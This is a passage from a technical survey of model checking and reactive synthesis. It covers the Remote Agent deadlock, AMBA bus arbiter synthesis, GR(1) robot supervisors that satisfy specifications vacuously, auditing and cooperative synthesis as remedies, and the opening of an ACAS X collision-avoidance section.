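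Ron Garret, who wrote the executive's programming language, recalled the episode in a 2022 interview, CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*. He said that the language made deadlocks impossible and that the team had a formal proof of this. But the proof assumed that programmers would use only that language's constructs, and one programmer, unable to make a task work that way, had called a lower-level LISP function. Garret's account of how the flight continued differs from the 1999 report, and the published 1997 study was not a proof of this kind. His explanation of the error is still plausible, and it suggests that a guarantee can also depend on programmers' habits.

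### A weekend with the source code

The Ames group offered to help and received the executive's source code that Friday. They knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and they decided to try to find the error before the flight team returned on Monday.

Half of the group read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and handed them to the other half without naming the suspected error. The second half spent most of its time understanding these lines and by Sunday morning had written a small model in Java. They checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool that translates Java programs into PROMELA so that SPIN can check them. The group had developed the tool because translating by hand had taken so long in 1997. SPIN reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred during the flight.

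People in both halves of the group had recognised the pattern from 1997, so they needed to check only a fragment of the executive, small enough to abstract in about two hours. The model checker then confirmed their suspicion by producing an order of steps that leads to the deadlock. The group might not have found an unfamiliar error in one weekend.

The event counters can grow without limit, which would give even this small model infinitely many states, so the group made them count 0, 1, 2 and then start again at 0. As a result, the model can behave differently from the program. If three events arrive between two tests, the model's counter is back at its old value and the task goes to sleep, whereas the real task would detect the change. The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false conditions, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". The tool used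 an automatic prover to work out how each program statement changes these conditions, and it allowed both values where the prover could not decide. This can produce false alarms but does not hide errors.

*Model Checking Programs*, a later paper on Java PathFinder, cites Remote Agent as evidence that checking a design is not enough. The paper attributes many deadlocks to details that programmers add at a lower level than the design covers.

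### Checking the plans

The 1997 study checked the executive, the program that carried out plans. A correct executive will still carry out a bad plan, and Remote Agent's planner was checked only by testing. Nayak and colleagues tested it on about 200 combinations of initial state and goals, chosen so that every pair of parameter values occurred in at least one test. This exposed most of the planner's bugs, but it could not reliably find failures that depended on three values at once, such as the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photographs and the duration of a turn. Late in the project, the team worked out by hand the 25 moments at which the structure of a new plan would change, and tested around each one. They concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, and prepared procedures for that case.

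Model checkers can also check plans. A planner works from a description of the available activities and their conditions and effects. *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, presents a tool that translates this description into PROMELA. The user then runs SPIN to check the claim that no sequence of activities reaches the goal. If one does, SPIN returns that sequence as a counterexample, which the user can use as a plan.

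The example is a rover that drills, stores the results and transmits them. In the first plan SPIN returned, the rover transmitted before drilling, because the description did not require the data buffer to be full. With that requirement added, SPIN found no plan. The battery began at 75 units and could gain 25 from charging, but drilling used 70 and transmitting used 30. That would leave nothing, and the rules required at least 10. Raising both the starting charge and the battery's capacity by 10 units produced a sensible plan.

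The group also applied the tool to the planner aboard Earth Observing 1, a satellite that chose some of its own photographs. The description ran to about 7,300 lines and contained more than 100 activities. They checked whether any plan would read from and write to the data recorder at the same time, and found no violation in 2.5 billion states. The search took eight hours on eight processors but did not cover the whole state space, so the result is not a proof. The translation also left out durations, so the check would not reveal an activity that takes too long.

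### Later flight software

Model checking did not become routine for autonomous spacecraft. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) surveys later missions and finds that most of the effort went into testing, code reviews and safety reviews. Formal methods were usually limited to static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes without running it. Leading experts did use SPIN for the Mars rover Curiosity, on critical code in which several tasks run at once. Chien thinks the need for such expertise is one reason the method remains rare. Engineers must also write specifications, which may themselves be wrong, and spacecraft combine geometry, continuous quantities and several time scales, which model checkers handle badly.

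The newer rover Perseverance has carried its own planner since October 2023. Its engineers verified about 56,000 lines of code with reviews, static analysers and tests, including scenarios drawn from about a year of the rover's operations. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days by December 2025.

That same month, Perseverance also made two drives along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated each drive in detail before sending the route to the rover. The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables, according to R&D World. Each simulated drive follows a single course of events, as did each run on Remote Agent's testbeds.

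## Synthesising a controller for the AMBA bus

Engineers wrote the Futurebus+ protocol and the Remote Agent executive by hand, and model checkers then found errors in them. Reactive synthesis instead computes the controller from the specification, or shows that none exists.

The synthesis problem is older than model checking. According to *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022), its present definition is usually credited to the logician Alonzo Church, who posed it in 1957. Church asked for a procedure that takes a requirement relating a circuit's inputs to its outputs and produces a circuit that satisfies the requirement for every sequence of inputs. The circuit must choose each output before it sees later inputs. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game, and Michael Rabin solved it differently soon afterwards. Their methods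 were impractical because their running time could grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### A game against the environment

At each step of the infinite game, the environment chooses the inputs, and the controller sees them and then chooses the outputs. The controller wins if the resulting path satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs. If it has none, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counter-strategy. Büchi and Landweber proved that whichever side wins can do so with finite memory. A controller that wins against the worst inputs also handles ordinary ones, so using the game does not require believing that the environment is hostile.

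Take an arbiter for a resource that two clients share. The inputs r₁ and r₂ are true when client 1 or client 2 is requesting the resource, and the outputs g₁ and g₂ grant it. The specification has three rules:

1. G not (g₁ and g₂). There are never two grants at once.
2. G (r₁ → F g₁). Every request from client 1 eventually leads to a grant.
3. G (r₂ → F g₂). The same holds for client 2.

The controller can win by granting the resource to client 1 at odd-numbered steps and to client 2 at even-numbered steps. No request waits more than one step. But this controller ignores its inputs, so it often grants the resource to a client that has not asked for it. A designer might therefore add a fourth rule, that each client receives a grant only at steps when it requests the resource: G (g₁ → r₁) and G (g₂ → r₂).

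The specification is now unrealizable. The environment's counter-strategy is to raise both requests at the first step and none afterwards. The controller can grant at most one of them at that step. The other client must still receive a grant, but it never requests again, so the fourth rule forbids granting it access at any later step.

The four rules do not contradict each other, though. If client 1 requests at the first step and client 2 at the second, the arbiter can grant each request at once and satisfy all four. One such path is enough to make the specification satisfiable, but the arbiter cannot make the clients take turns. Two early methods, Clarke and Emerson's in 1981 and Zohar Manna and Pierre Wolper's in 1984, built programs by testing for satisfiability. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, point out that this approach ignores the need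 to treat the environment as an adversary. Satisfiability is enough only if the designer also controls the clients.

The four rules become realizable again under the environment assumption that each client keeps requesting until it receives a grant: G (r₁ and not g₁ → X r₁), and likewise for client 2. A controller can then satisfy the rules by remembering which client it served last.

| Requests | Grant if client 1 was served last | Grant if client 2 was served last |
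|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Client 1 only | Client 1 | Client 1 |
| Client 2 only | Client 2 | Client 2 |
| Both | Client 2 | Client 1 |

When both clients request, one waits one step. The assumption ensures that this client is still requesting when its turn comes, so the fourth rule permits the grant.

### Why synthesis from LTL is expensive

In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner addressed the problem for specifications in LTL. Like LTL model checking, their algorithm first converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. This automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that more than one move is possible at the same step. The one for the level crossing could move from "waiting" to "watching" at any step when the gate was down, and the right moment depended on what happened later. A model checker can try every possible move because it searches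 complete paths, but a controller has to act without knowing the future. Pnueli and Rosner therefore converted the automaton into a deterministic one, which can cause a second exponential increase in size.

No algorithm can avoid the double exponential in the worst case. The value of 2^(2ⁿ) is 65,536 when n is 4, about 4.3 billion when n is 5, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ when n is 6. Bloem and colleagues recall that the result gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

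### The GR(1) form

Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar found a way forward in 2006 by restricting what a specification may contain. Their form has the name generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

(GF p₁ and … and GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ and … and GF qₙ)

GF p means that p holds infinitely often. Each p is an assumption that something in the environment keeps happening, as trains kept leaving the level crossing, and each q is a guarantee that the controller must keep fulfilling. The p's and q's are statements about a single state, without temporal operators. The controller and the environment also each have an initial condition and rules about single steps, such as "never two grants at once" or "a waiting client keeps requesting".

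Many requirements fit this form after some rewriting. "Every request is eventually granted" becomes "infinitely often, no request is waiting", with one extra variable to record whether a request is waiting. For requirements about a longer sequence of events, the user can supply a small deterministic automaton, whose states become extra variables. The algorithm therefore avoids both of the exponential conversions. Some LTL requirements still don't fit, such as a list of separate conditions like "if p₁ recurs forever, so does q₁, and if p₂ recurs forever, so does q₂".

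The algorithm applies one operation in three nested loops. Given a set of states, the operation finds every state from which the controller can force the next step into that set, meaning that for each choice of inputs, some choice of outputs leads there.

1. The outer loop keeps a set W of states from which the controller may still be able to win. W starts with all states and can only shrink.
2. For each guarantee q, the middle loop collects the states from which the controller can reach q and then stay in W. It starts with the states where q holds and the controller can force the next step into W, then adds states that are one forced step further away.
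3. The inner loop adds states from which the controller can wait, in a region where some assumption p is false, until it can get a step closer to q.
4. States that the middle loop fails to collect for some guarantee drop out of W. The process repeats until W stops changing.

The inner loop is needed because the controller cannot always force progress. Suppose control of the bus can change only when a memory device signals that it is ready. While the device is busy, the controller can only hold its position. If the device becomes ready, the controller gets closer to its guarantee. If the device stays busy forever, the assumption "GF ready" fails, so the whole implication is true. The implication would also be true if the controller itself had made the assumption fail.

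On the two-client arbiter, with the assumption that clients keep requesting, the loops finish quickly. The step rules permit eight combinations of requests and grants. The first guarantee, q₁, is that client 1 is not requesting or has the grant, which holds in five of them. In the other three, client 1 is waiting, but the controller can serve it at the next step, so the second round of the middle loop adds these too. The same is true for client 2 and its guarantee, q₂, so W keeps all eight combinations and the controller can win from any of them. The strategy works towards q₁ until it holds, then towards q₂, then towards q₁ again.

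The number of operations is at most proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states. Three nested loops would normally give N³, but later rounds can start from the results of earlier ones. Each operation works on a whole set of states, represented by a binary decision diagram. N still doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so GR(1) avoids the double exponential but not state-space explosion.

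### The first AMBA arbiter

AMBA is a family of standards from ARM, a chip designer, that specifies how the parts of a chip communicate. Its Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB) connects up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, to up to 16 slaves, such as memories. Masters start transfers and slaves respond to them. An arbiter decides which master may use the bus, and the standard leaves how it decides to whoever designs the chip.

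A group that included Roderick Bloem, Barbara Jobstmann and Pnueli first specified and synthesised such an arbiter in 2007. The specification that Bloem and colleagues set out in 2011 has four assumptions:

1. A master that has locked the bus for a burst of unspecified length eventually withdraws its request.
2. The slaves are ready infinitely often.
3. A master asks for a lock only while it is also requesting the bus.
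4. All input signals are off at the start.

The eleven guarantees require, among other things, that a new access starts only after the slave is ready, that nothing interrupts a locked burst, and that only master 0, the default, can receive the bus without having requested it. The fairness guarantee has the GR(1) form: each master, infinitely often, either is not requesting the bus or owns it. A master that withdraws its request therefore loses its claim, which avoids the trap in the two-client example. ARM's standard does not require fairness, but without this guarantee the arbiter would not have to serve any master.

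Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Deciding that the specification was realizable took only a small part of this time. Most of it went into constructing the strategy, and above all into reordering decision diagrams to keep them small. The resulting circuit gave the masters turns in rotation. For one master it was about as large as a circuit designed by hand, but for ten it was about a hundred times larger, because the hand-made design hardly grows with the number of masters. Ten masters took less time than nine, and Bloem and colleagues write that they do not know why.

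Bloem and colleagues thought the specification described the arbiter better than a hand-written program, since it was short and easy to change. As anecdotal evidence that people without training in formal methods can read it, they report that staff at ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a draft. Synthesis removes the need to verify the circuit, but someone still has to validate the specification. In the group's experience, mistakes in the specification are obvious at once, because it becomes unrealizable or the circuit behaves nonsensically, but their cause can be hard to find.

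A synthesised controller may also do anything once the environment breaks an assumption. For each output, the tool works out in which situations the output must be on and in which it must be off. A situation that can arise only if an assumption fails belongs to neither group, so the tool assigns it whichever value simplifies the circuit. An engineer writing an arbiter by hand would probably make it react sensibly to a misbehaving device, but a synthesised arbiter is guaranteed to do so only if the specification requires it. Bloem and colleagues cite later algorithms they designed to produce "reasonable" behaviour when the environment fails.

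### The missing assumptions

Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, rewrote the specification with nine assumptions and twelve guarantees. In the journal version, Godhal and colleagues (2013) state that the old specification lacked important assumptions. It did not use a signal with which a master marks each transfer as the first of a sequence, a continuation or idle. The new assumptions include, for example, that every sequence begins with a transfer marked as first, that an idle step is never followed directly by a continuation, and that control signals keep their values while the slave is not ready. The rewritten specification also incorporated ARM's statement of when a master should release its lock, which made two auxiliary variables in the old specification redundant.

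Godhal and colleagues ran both specifications through the same synthesis tool. For the old specification, they used the better of the published figure and their own.

| Masters | Old specification, time | Old specification, gates | New specification, time | New specification, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 s | 982 | 1 s | 182 |
| 5 | 200 s | 9,033 | 53 s | 920 |
| 8 | 7,931 s | 36,000 | 146 s | 2,431 |
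| 10 | 18,789 s | 45,912 | 630 s | 2,825 |
| 16 | no result | no result | 3,630 s | 6,056 |

With the new specification, synthesising a controller for 16 masters, the most that the standard permits, took about an hour. The specification still left out some optional features, such as a slave's ability to split a burst and finish it later.

The old specification was realizable, so the omission did not produce the obvious symptoms that Bloem and colleagues describe. A controller synthesised with an assumption missing is still correct, but it must handle events that never happen, which can require extra time and gates. A false assumption is more dangerous because it voids the guarantee, and the synthesis tool does not report this. Adding assumptions makes the controller's task easier, so a designer who wants a faster result has a reason to add too many.

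One of the original four assumptions may be an example. Bloem and colleagues write that the standard forbids a master from requesting the bus forever during a locked burst of unspecified length. Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann (2016), in *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*, found that this assumption is not explicit in the standard. They replaced it with the weaker assumption that the master eventually withdraws its request for the lock but may keep requesting the bus.

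Godhal and colleagues also synthesised a master with 157 gates and a slave with 214, each in less than half a minute. When a component's environment consists of other components, one has to check that the guarantees of each cover the assumptions of the others. The arbiter's specification assumes that slaves are ready infinitely often. The 2010 paper's nine guarantees for the slave require it to signal "ready" when it is not selected, but none requires a selected slave ever to become ready. The synthesised slave may do so anyway.

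### More masters, and any number of masters

Filippidis and colleagues synthesised arbiters for up to 33 masters, and needed about five minutes for 16. They replaced the array of per-master lock signals with two variables, which left the environment fewer choices. They also merged the separate fairness guarantees into one automaton that goes through the masters in turn. Further experiments showed that the merging helped mainly because their synthesis tool, SLUGS, was set to stop reordering the decision diagrams in its last phase, when it combined the strategies for the separate guarantees. Without reordering, the diagrams grew exponentially. With reordering on throughout, the separate guarantees caused no such growth. At least in SLUGS, then, part of the problem's apparent difficulty came from the tool.

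*Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2014) synthesises a small component that serves one master and can be copied to handle any number of masters. The components form a ring and pass a token round it, and only the holder of the token may grant the bus. Under certain conditions, such rings have a cutoff of two, meaning that if every component behaves correctly in a ring of two, every component behaves correctly in a ring of any size. This is possible because a component receives no information about the number of others, only the token when it comes back round.

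The component has 14 states. The tool found no solution to the whole specification within five hours, so the researchers divided the task by hand. They first synthesised a component for locked bursts of four transfers, which took 16 minutes, and then extended it to the other kinds of access in little more than a minute. Master 0 needed a separate component, which the tool could synthesise only after they shortened the bursts. The design also responds more slowly than an ordinary arbiter, because a master may have to wait for the token even when no other master has requested the bus. They therefore had to weaken one guarantee, that master 0 gets the bus at once when there are no requests.

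### Controllers for infinitely many states

In AMBA every variable has finitely many values, but Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, look for controllers that work with unbounded numbers. Their main example is a robot on a track that must keep visiting both ends, *min* and *max*. At each step the robot can stay or move one place, and the wind may push it one place in either direction. The specification assumes that the wind does not always blow the same way. The goal is a single program that works for every track.

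Their tool, Prasanva, solves the game for a few particular tracks and looks for a general program that fits all the solutions. It then tries to prove the program correct with an inductive invariant and a ranking function. If the proof fails, the tool adds the track on which it failed to its examples and starts again. In one run the first two tracks went from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. On both, *min* + 1 equals *max* − 1, and the tool produced a program that used *max* − 1 where it should have used *min* + 1. The proof failed for the track from −4 to 0, and with this third example the tool found the right program.

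Prasanva solved 29 of 31 test problems within five minutes each, while the rival tools Issy and sweap synthesised none and two. Maderbacher and Bloem chose the problems to suit their question, so the results are little evidence of how the tools compare on other kinds of specification. They also prove that the general problem is undecidable, even when each single track is solvable, so no tool can solve every problem of this type.

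### The synthesis competition and reasoning models

Developers have compared synthesis tools every year since 2014 in the SYNTCOMP competition. The tool Strix led the LTL realizability tracks for years. SemML, which uses machine learning to guide its search, then won them, as its developers report in *SemML*. In 2025 the LTL synthesis track had 1,586 specifications, each with a limit of 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory. The tool ltlsynt won by solving 1,297, and SemML solved 1,295, according to *Natural Synthesis* (2026). Both left nearly a fifth unsolved. The track allows any LTL specification, and LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

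*Natural Synthesis* describes a method that outperforms these tools. A large reasoning model, which is a language model trained to reason at length before answering, writes a circuit in a hardware description language. A model checker then checks the circuit against the specification. If the circuit fails, the reasoning model receives the result and tries again. As with the neural networks that search for hardware certificates, the guarantee comes from the check, so the reasoning model's mistakes don't affect it. The same kind of check can show that a specification is unrealizable, by verifying a counter-strategy instead of a circuit.

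In a workshop version, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) extend the method to systems of any size and to specifications in ordinary language. A model checker cannot test a circuit against an English sentence, so a person or a program must first translate the sentence into a formula. That formula needs validating like any other specification.

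## Synthesised robot supervisors that meet the specification and miss the goal

A GR(1) specification is an implication, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption fail instead of fulfilling the guarantees. Robots have many opportunities to do this because they share their space with the doors, people and machines that the assumptions describe.

### A robot that keeps the door shut

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) uses the example of a robot and a door to explain the problem. The version below changes the paper's rules slightly so that readers can work through it by hand.

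A robot has to keep visiting both of two rooms. It can be at the back of the first room, beside the door in the first room, or in the second room. It moves at most one place per step and can pass through the door only when the door is open. At each step the door moves first, and the robot sees the result before it moves. There are two assumptions:

1. The door does not open or close while the robot stands beside it.
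2. The door is open infinitely often, GF (door open).

One controller that fulfils the guarantees keeps the robot at the back of the room until the door opens, then moves it to the door. Once the robot is there, the door cannot close, so the robot goes through and comes back the next time it finds the door open.

Another controller sends the robot to the door whenever the door is closed and keeps it there. Under the first assumption, the door can't open while the robot is there, so the second assumption fails and the specification requires nothing more. The implication is therefore true even though the robot never reaches the second room. A model checker given the same formula would pass both controllers.

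Synthesis tools can produce controllers that meet the specification but miss the goal. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a six-cell maze in which a robot must keep visiting two corners. A second robot, which is part of the environment, can block the way, but the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. The GR(1) tool SLUGS returned a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to leave its corner, moves into that corner and stays there forever.

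Ehlers and colleagues trace this behaviour to the inner loop of the GR(1) algorithm, which doesn't distinguish between a robot waiting for a door that may still open and a robot keeping the door shut by where it stands.

### Testing for well-separation

A specification is well-separated if the controller can never force the environment to break an assumption. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed a test that reuses the ordinary synthesis algorithm:

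1. Keep all the assumptions.
2. Delete the controller's initial conditions and step rules, and replace its goals with one that it can never reach, GF false.
3. Solve the new game. The controller can win it only by making an assumption fail, so if it wins from any state that the environment's rules allow, the specification is not well-separated.

The door example fails this test because the robot wins the new game by standing beside the closed door. If the first assumption only prevented an open door from closing, the door could open at any time and the robot would lose the new game. The specification would then be well-separated, and the useful controller would still work. Ehlers and colleagues object that a designer can't rely on such corrections, because there may be many cases that need one, and they may be hard to find.

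Maoz and Ringert's tools compute a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the problem. In the door example, this set contains both assumptions, since the door could satisfy either one alone. They tried the tools on 79 specifications and found the problem was common.

### Supervisors that react to success and failure

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in software that runs on real robots. Its synthesised supervisors decide what a robot does next but leave the details to separate programs called capabilities, such as "move", "grab item" or "plan a flight segment". The supervisor activates one capability at a time, and at the next step that capability reports completion or failure. A step lasts as long as the capability needs. SLUGS synthesises a strategy from a GR(1) specification, and another program translates the strategy into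 a state machine that the robot can execute.

The researchers used four tasks:

- A coffee maker repeatedly detects a button press, grinds and brews.
- A farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. A crossing can fail.
- A simulated mobile robot fetches butter and bread from a kitchen and puts them on the dining table.
- A quadcopter flies through four gates and returns home.

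The coffee maker has one version without failures and another with them. The mobile robot also has two versions, and in one it must first open the fridge and the pantry. This makes six comparisons.

Each comparison covered two encodings of the capabilities. One-hot encoding uses a separate yes-or-no variable for each capability and each report. Enumerated encoding gives each capability a number, and all capabilities share two variables for reporting. For the quadcopter, enumerated encoding reduces the environment's variables from 84 to 2 and the supervisor's from 91 to 46.

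### Two ways to say that retries eventually succeed

If a capability may fail every time, no supervisor can guarantee the task. Conner and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with this.

The formulation they call Fair-Outcome adds an assumption for every capability that can fail:

GF (capability active → X capability completed)

The other formulation, System-Goal, has no such assumption and weakens the guarantee instead:

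GF (goal reached or a capability has just failed)

System-Goal requires the supervisor to reach the goal if only finitely many failures occur. If failures keep recurring, the supervisor can satisfy System-Goal without reaching the goal, even when some attempts succeed in between.

Fair-Outcome made the specification unrealizable for the river crossing and both versions of the mobile robot, although it may look like the more natural formulation. These supervisors must log each failure before they try again. During the logging step the "move" capability is inactive, so "if it is active, it completes next" is true simply because no move is being attempted. The environment can therefore fail every move and still satisfy the assumption.

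The obvious repair is to have the specification remember that a completion is outstanding. Conner and colleagues added a "pending" flag, which goes up when the supervisor activates a capability and comes down only when the capability completes. The assumption becomes

GF (pending → X capability completed)

Logging a failure no longer satisfies this assumption, because the flag stays up. The specifications became realizable, but the supervisor could now break the assumption by activating "move", receiving a failure and never activating "move" again. The flag then stays up forever, and no completion can arrive because a capability reports only after an activation. The assumption fails, so the specification no longer requires the supervisor to reach the goal.

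SLUGS synthesised strategies that meet the specification but miss the goal. In one strategy for the mobile robot, three states form a cycle with no way out, in which the robot keeps trying to put an item down and never moves again. Conner and colleagues call such a cycle a goal-unreachable trap. They synthesised strategies for the version without doors under two encodings and 22 variable declaration orders, and all 44 contained a trap. They also found traps in the version with doors and in the quadcopter's strategies under both encodings. For the quadcopter with the one-hot encoding, SLUGS took 9.4 hours to establish that the specification was realizable.

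Neither the running time nor the size of the decision diagrams clearly indicated a problem. For the mobile robot without doors, the largest diagrams were within 6 per cent of the size of those for System-Goal, and deciding realizability took 1.4 to 2 times as long.

Conner and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying a pending capability. For both specifications they tested, the coffee maker and the mobile robot, SLUGS returned the same states and transitions as before, including the mobile robot's trap. The new guarantee was on the same side of the implication as the goal, so once the assumption was broken, neither had to be met.

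### The formulation that worked throughout

Only the System-Goal formulation without pending flags produced executable supervisors in all six comparisons under both encodings. The table gives the time SLUGS took to decide realizability and the number of states left after merging equivalent ones.

| Task | One-hot, time | Enumerated, time | One-hot, states | Enumerated, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
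| Coffee, no failures | 0.08 ms | 0.05 ms | 3.5 | 4 |
| Coffee, with failures | 2.1 ms | 0.06 ms | 3 | 4 |
| River crossing | 54 ms | 91 ms | 23 | 23 |
| Mobile robot, no doors | 449 s | 149 s | 19 | 19 |
| Mobile robot, with doors | 25,842 s | 235 s | 27 | 27 |
| Quadcopter | 20 s | 9 s | 77 | 106 |

These figures are averages over random declaration orders, except in the row for the mobile robot with doors, which is the least reliable because each figure comes from a single run. When Conner and colleagues later tried 22 orders with the enumerated encoding, the slowest took 99 times as long as the fastest. They recommend enumerated encoding as a starting point for this tool because it was faster in five of the six comparisons, but they don't claim it is better in general.

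System-Goal avoids this problem partly because its guarantee is weaker. It contains no assumption about retries that the supervisor could break, but its guarantee would hold even if a motor failed every day forever. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable for the task.

### Auditing the strategy

Since a realizable specification can still produce a useless supervisor, Conner and colleagues built an auditor that examines each strategy before it becomes a program for the robot. The strategy is an ordinary finite graph, so the auditor can visit every state the supervisor can reach. It first looks for deadlocks and for breaches of the reporting protocol, such as a missing report or a report from an inactive capability. Then it searches for traps:

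1. Find every group of states in which the supervisor can cycle forever.
2. Mark the groups that contain a goal state.
3. Working backwards, mark every group from which some path leads to a marked one.
4. Report each group that remains unmarked as a trap.

The work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The longest audit of a newly synthesised strategy took 75 milliseconds, in a run that lasted 311 seconds.

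The auditor complements the test for well-separation, which examines the specification. Every trap came from a specification that was not well-separated, but several such specifications produced strategies without traps. With pending flags and Fair-Outcome, for example, the coffee maker and the river crossing failed the test but passed the audit.

The test can also report a problem that the supervisor would never cause. The mobile robot's specification assumed that the robot never carries two items at once. In practice this held because the supervisor's own rules forbade grabbing a second item, but the test deletes those rules, so it reports that the assumption could fail. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption in seven specifications to restrict the next state instead of the present one. Five specifications became well-separated, while the other two, which had Fair-Outcome with pending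 flags, kept their traps. None of the seven strategies changed.

Passing the audit means that a path to the goal remains from every reachable state, much like AG EF (gate up) at the level crossing, but the supervisor may never take that path. A supervisor passes even if it retries a failing capability forever, because the next attempt might succeed.

The designer also has to define the goal for the auditor. For the quadcopter, both a completed mission and a programmed abort counted, so a clean audit does not show that the mission will succeed. The capabilities must also report correctly, which the audit cannot check. The position-tracking system briefly dropped out in several of more than a dozen flights. Each time, the flight capability reported failure, and the supervisor logged it and landed the aircraft. The researchers describe this as qualitative evidence and did not record the outcomes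 systematically.

### Synthesis that leaves the assumptions satisfiable

Synthesis can also prevent these strategies. Ehlers and colleagues call a controller cooperative if, from every state it can reach, some continuation satisfies all the assumptions. The robot standing beside the closed door is not cooperative, because no continuation opens the door. A cooperative controller may block another robot for a while, but must eventually leave it a way out.

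This requirement is also about whether something remains possible, so LTL cannot express it and a designer cannot add it to the guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues therefore added a fourth nested loop to the algorithm's usual three. The worst-case running time still grows only with the square of the number of states, but the extra work can be considerable in practice. On a maze of 32 by 32 cells with about two million game positions, Ehlers and colleagues' own algorithm took 464 seconds, compared with 28 for standard synthesis. On a much smaller example, the times were 1.3 and 0.8 seconds.

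Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, likewise synthesise controllers that do not prevent any assumption from holding, even where they could.

Sometimes no cooperative controller exists, because the controller may be unable to stop the environment from reaching a state where the environment's own rules permit no further move. Ehlers and colleagues regard this as a sign of a faulty specification, which a person then has to correct. Cooperative synthesis also cannot establish that the assumptions are true, so although it keeps the robot from holding the door shut, the designer still has to find out whether anybody will open it.

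### Weakening a specification after an assumption breaks

An assumption can also fail even when the controller does nothing to cause it. One precaution is to make fewer assumptions. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* presents a method that removes assumptions until removing any of the remaining ones would make the specification unrealizable. Unnecessary assumptions were very common in the specifications tested, and removing them produced controllers that keep their guarantees in more environments.

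*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) shows how to revise a specification after a necessary assumption turns out to be false. Its example is the two-client arbiter, under its original three rules, with an extra input, *a*, which is true while the arbiter is active. A new guarantee requires the arbiter to grant nothing while inactive. To make the specification realizable, the designer assumes that the arbiter is always active, G *a*, but something deactivates it in operation.

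There are several ways to make the specification fit what happened:

1. Drop the assumption, along with the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants nothing. An earlier repair method chose this.
2. Assume only that the arbiter is active whenever it grants access, G ((g₁ or g₂) → *a*), and keep every guarantee.
3. Assume only that the arbiter is active again and again, GF *a*, and keep every guarantee.

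The first repair gives up a guarantee unnecessarily. The second, which Georgescu and colleagues present as an improvement, adds an assumption that is logically equivalent to the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants nothing. If the specification is read as a plain implication, the arbiter can break this assumption by granting access while inactive, and then it no longer has to meet any guarantee. The third repair avoids this problem because *a* depends only on the environment. The arbiter can serve one client at one active moment and the other client at the next.

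Georgescu and colleagues' program learns many such repairs and compares them by explicit criteria, including how much of the original specification each preserves. Across their five case studies, it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

Keeping every guarantee is a good reason to prefer a repair only if its new assumption is true. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose an assumption because it makes a specification realizable, and an automatic search for realizable repairs carries the same risk. The arbiter became inactive once, which is compatible with GF *a* but also with a permanent shutdown. Somebody who knows why the arbiter stopped has to decide which is more likely. If the shutdown is permanent, the new assumption is also false and the guarantees lapse again.

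## Verifying the ACAS X aircraft collision-avoidance policy

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the project to replace TCAS, the warning system that large passenger aircraft already had to carry. Engineers wrote a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a list of penalties, but nobody wrote the individual decisions. An optimisation program used the model and penalties to compute a large table that scores every possible piece of advice in every listed situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advice with the best score.

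The version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft advises only on vertical speed. Once a second it either displays "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to fly as before, or issues an advisory such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Needless advisories disturb pilots, so avoiding them is also a goal, though a much less important one.

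TCAS follows fixed rules about the geometry of the two flight paths. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) reports that the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed how badly such rules can handle a pilot who responds unexpectedly. The designers of ACAS X therefore modeled the behavior of pilots and aircraft with probabilities.

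### Markov decision processes

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a cost for each action in each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A transition system, by contrast, specifies which states can come next but not how likely they are.

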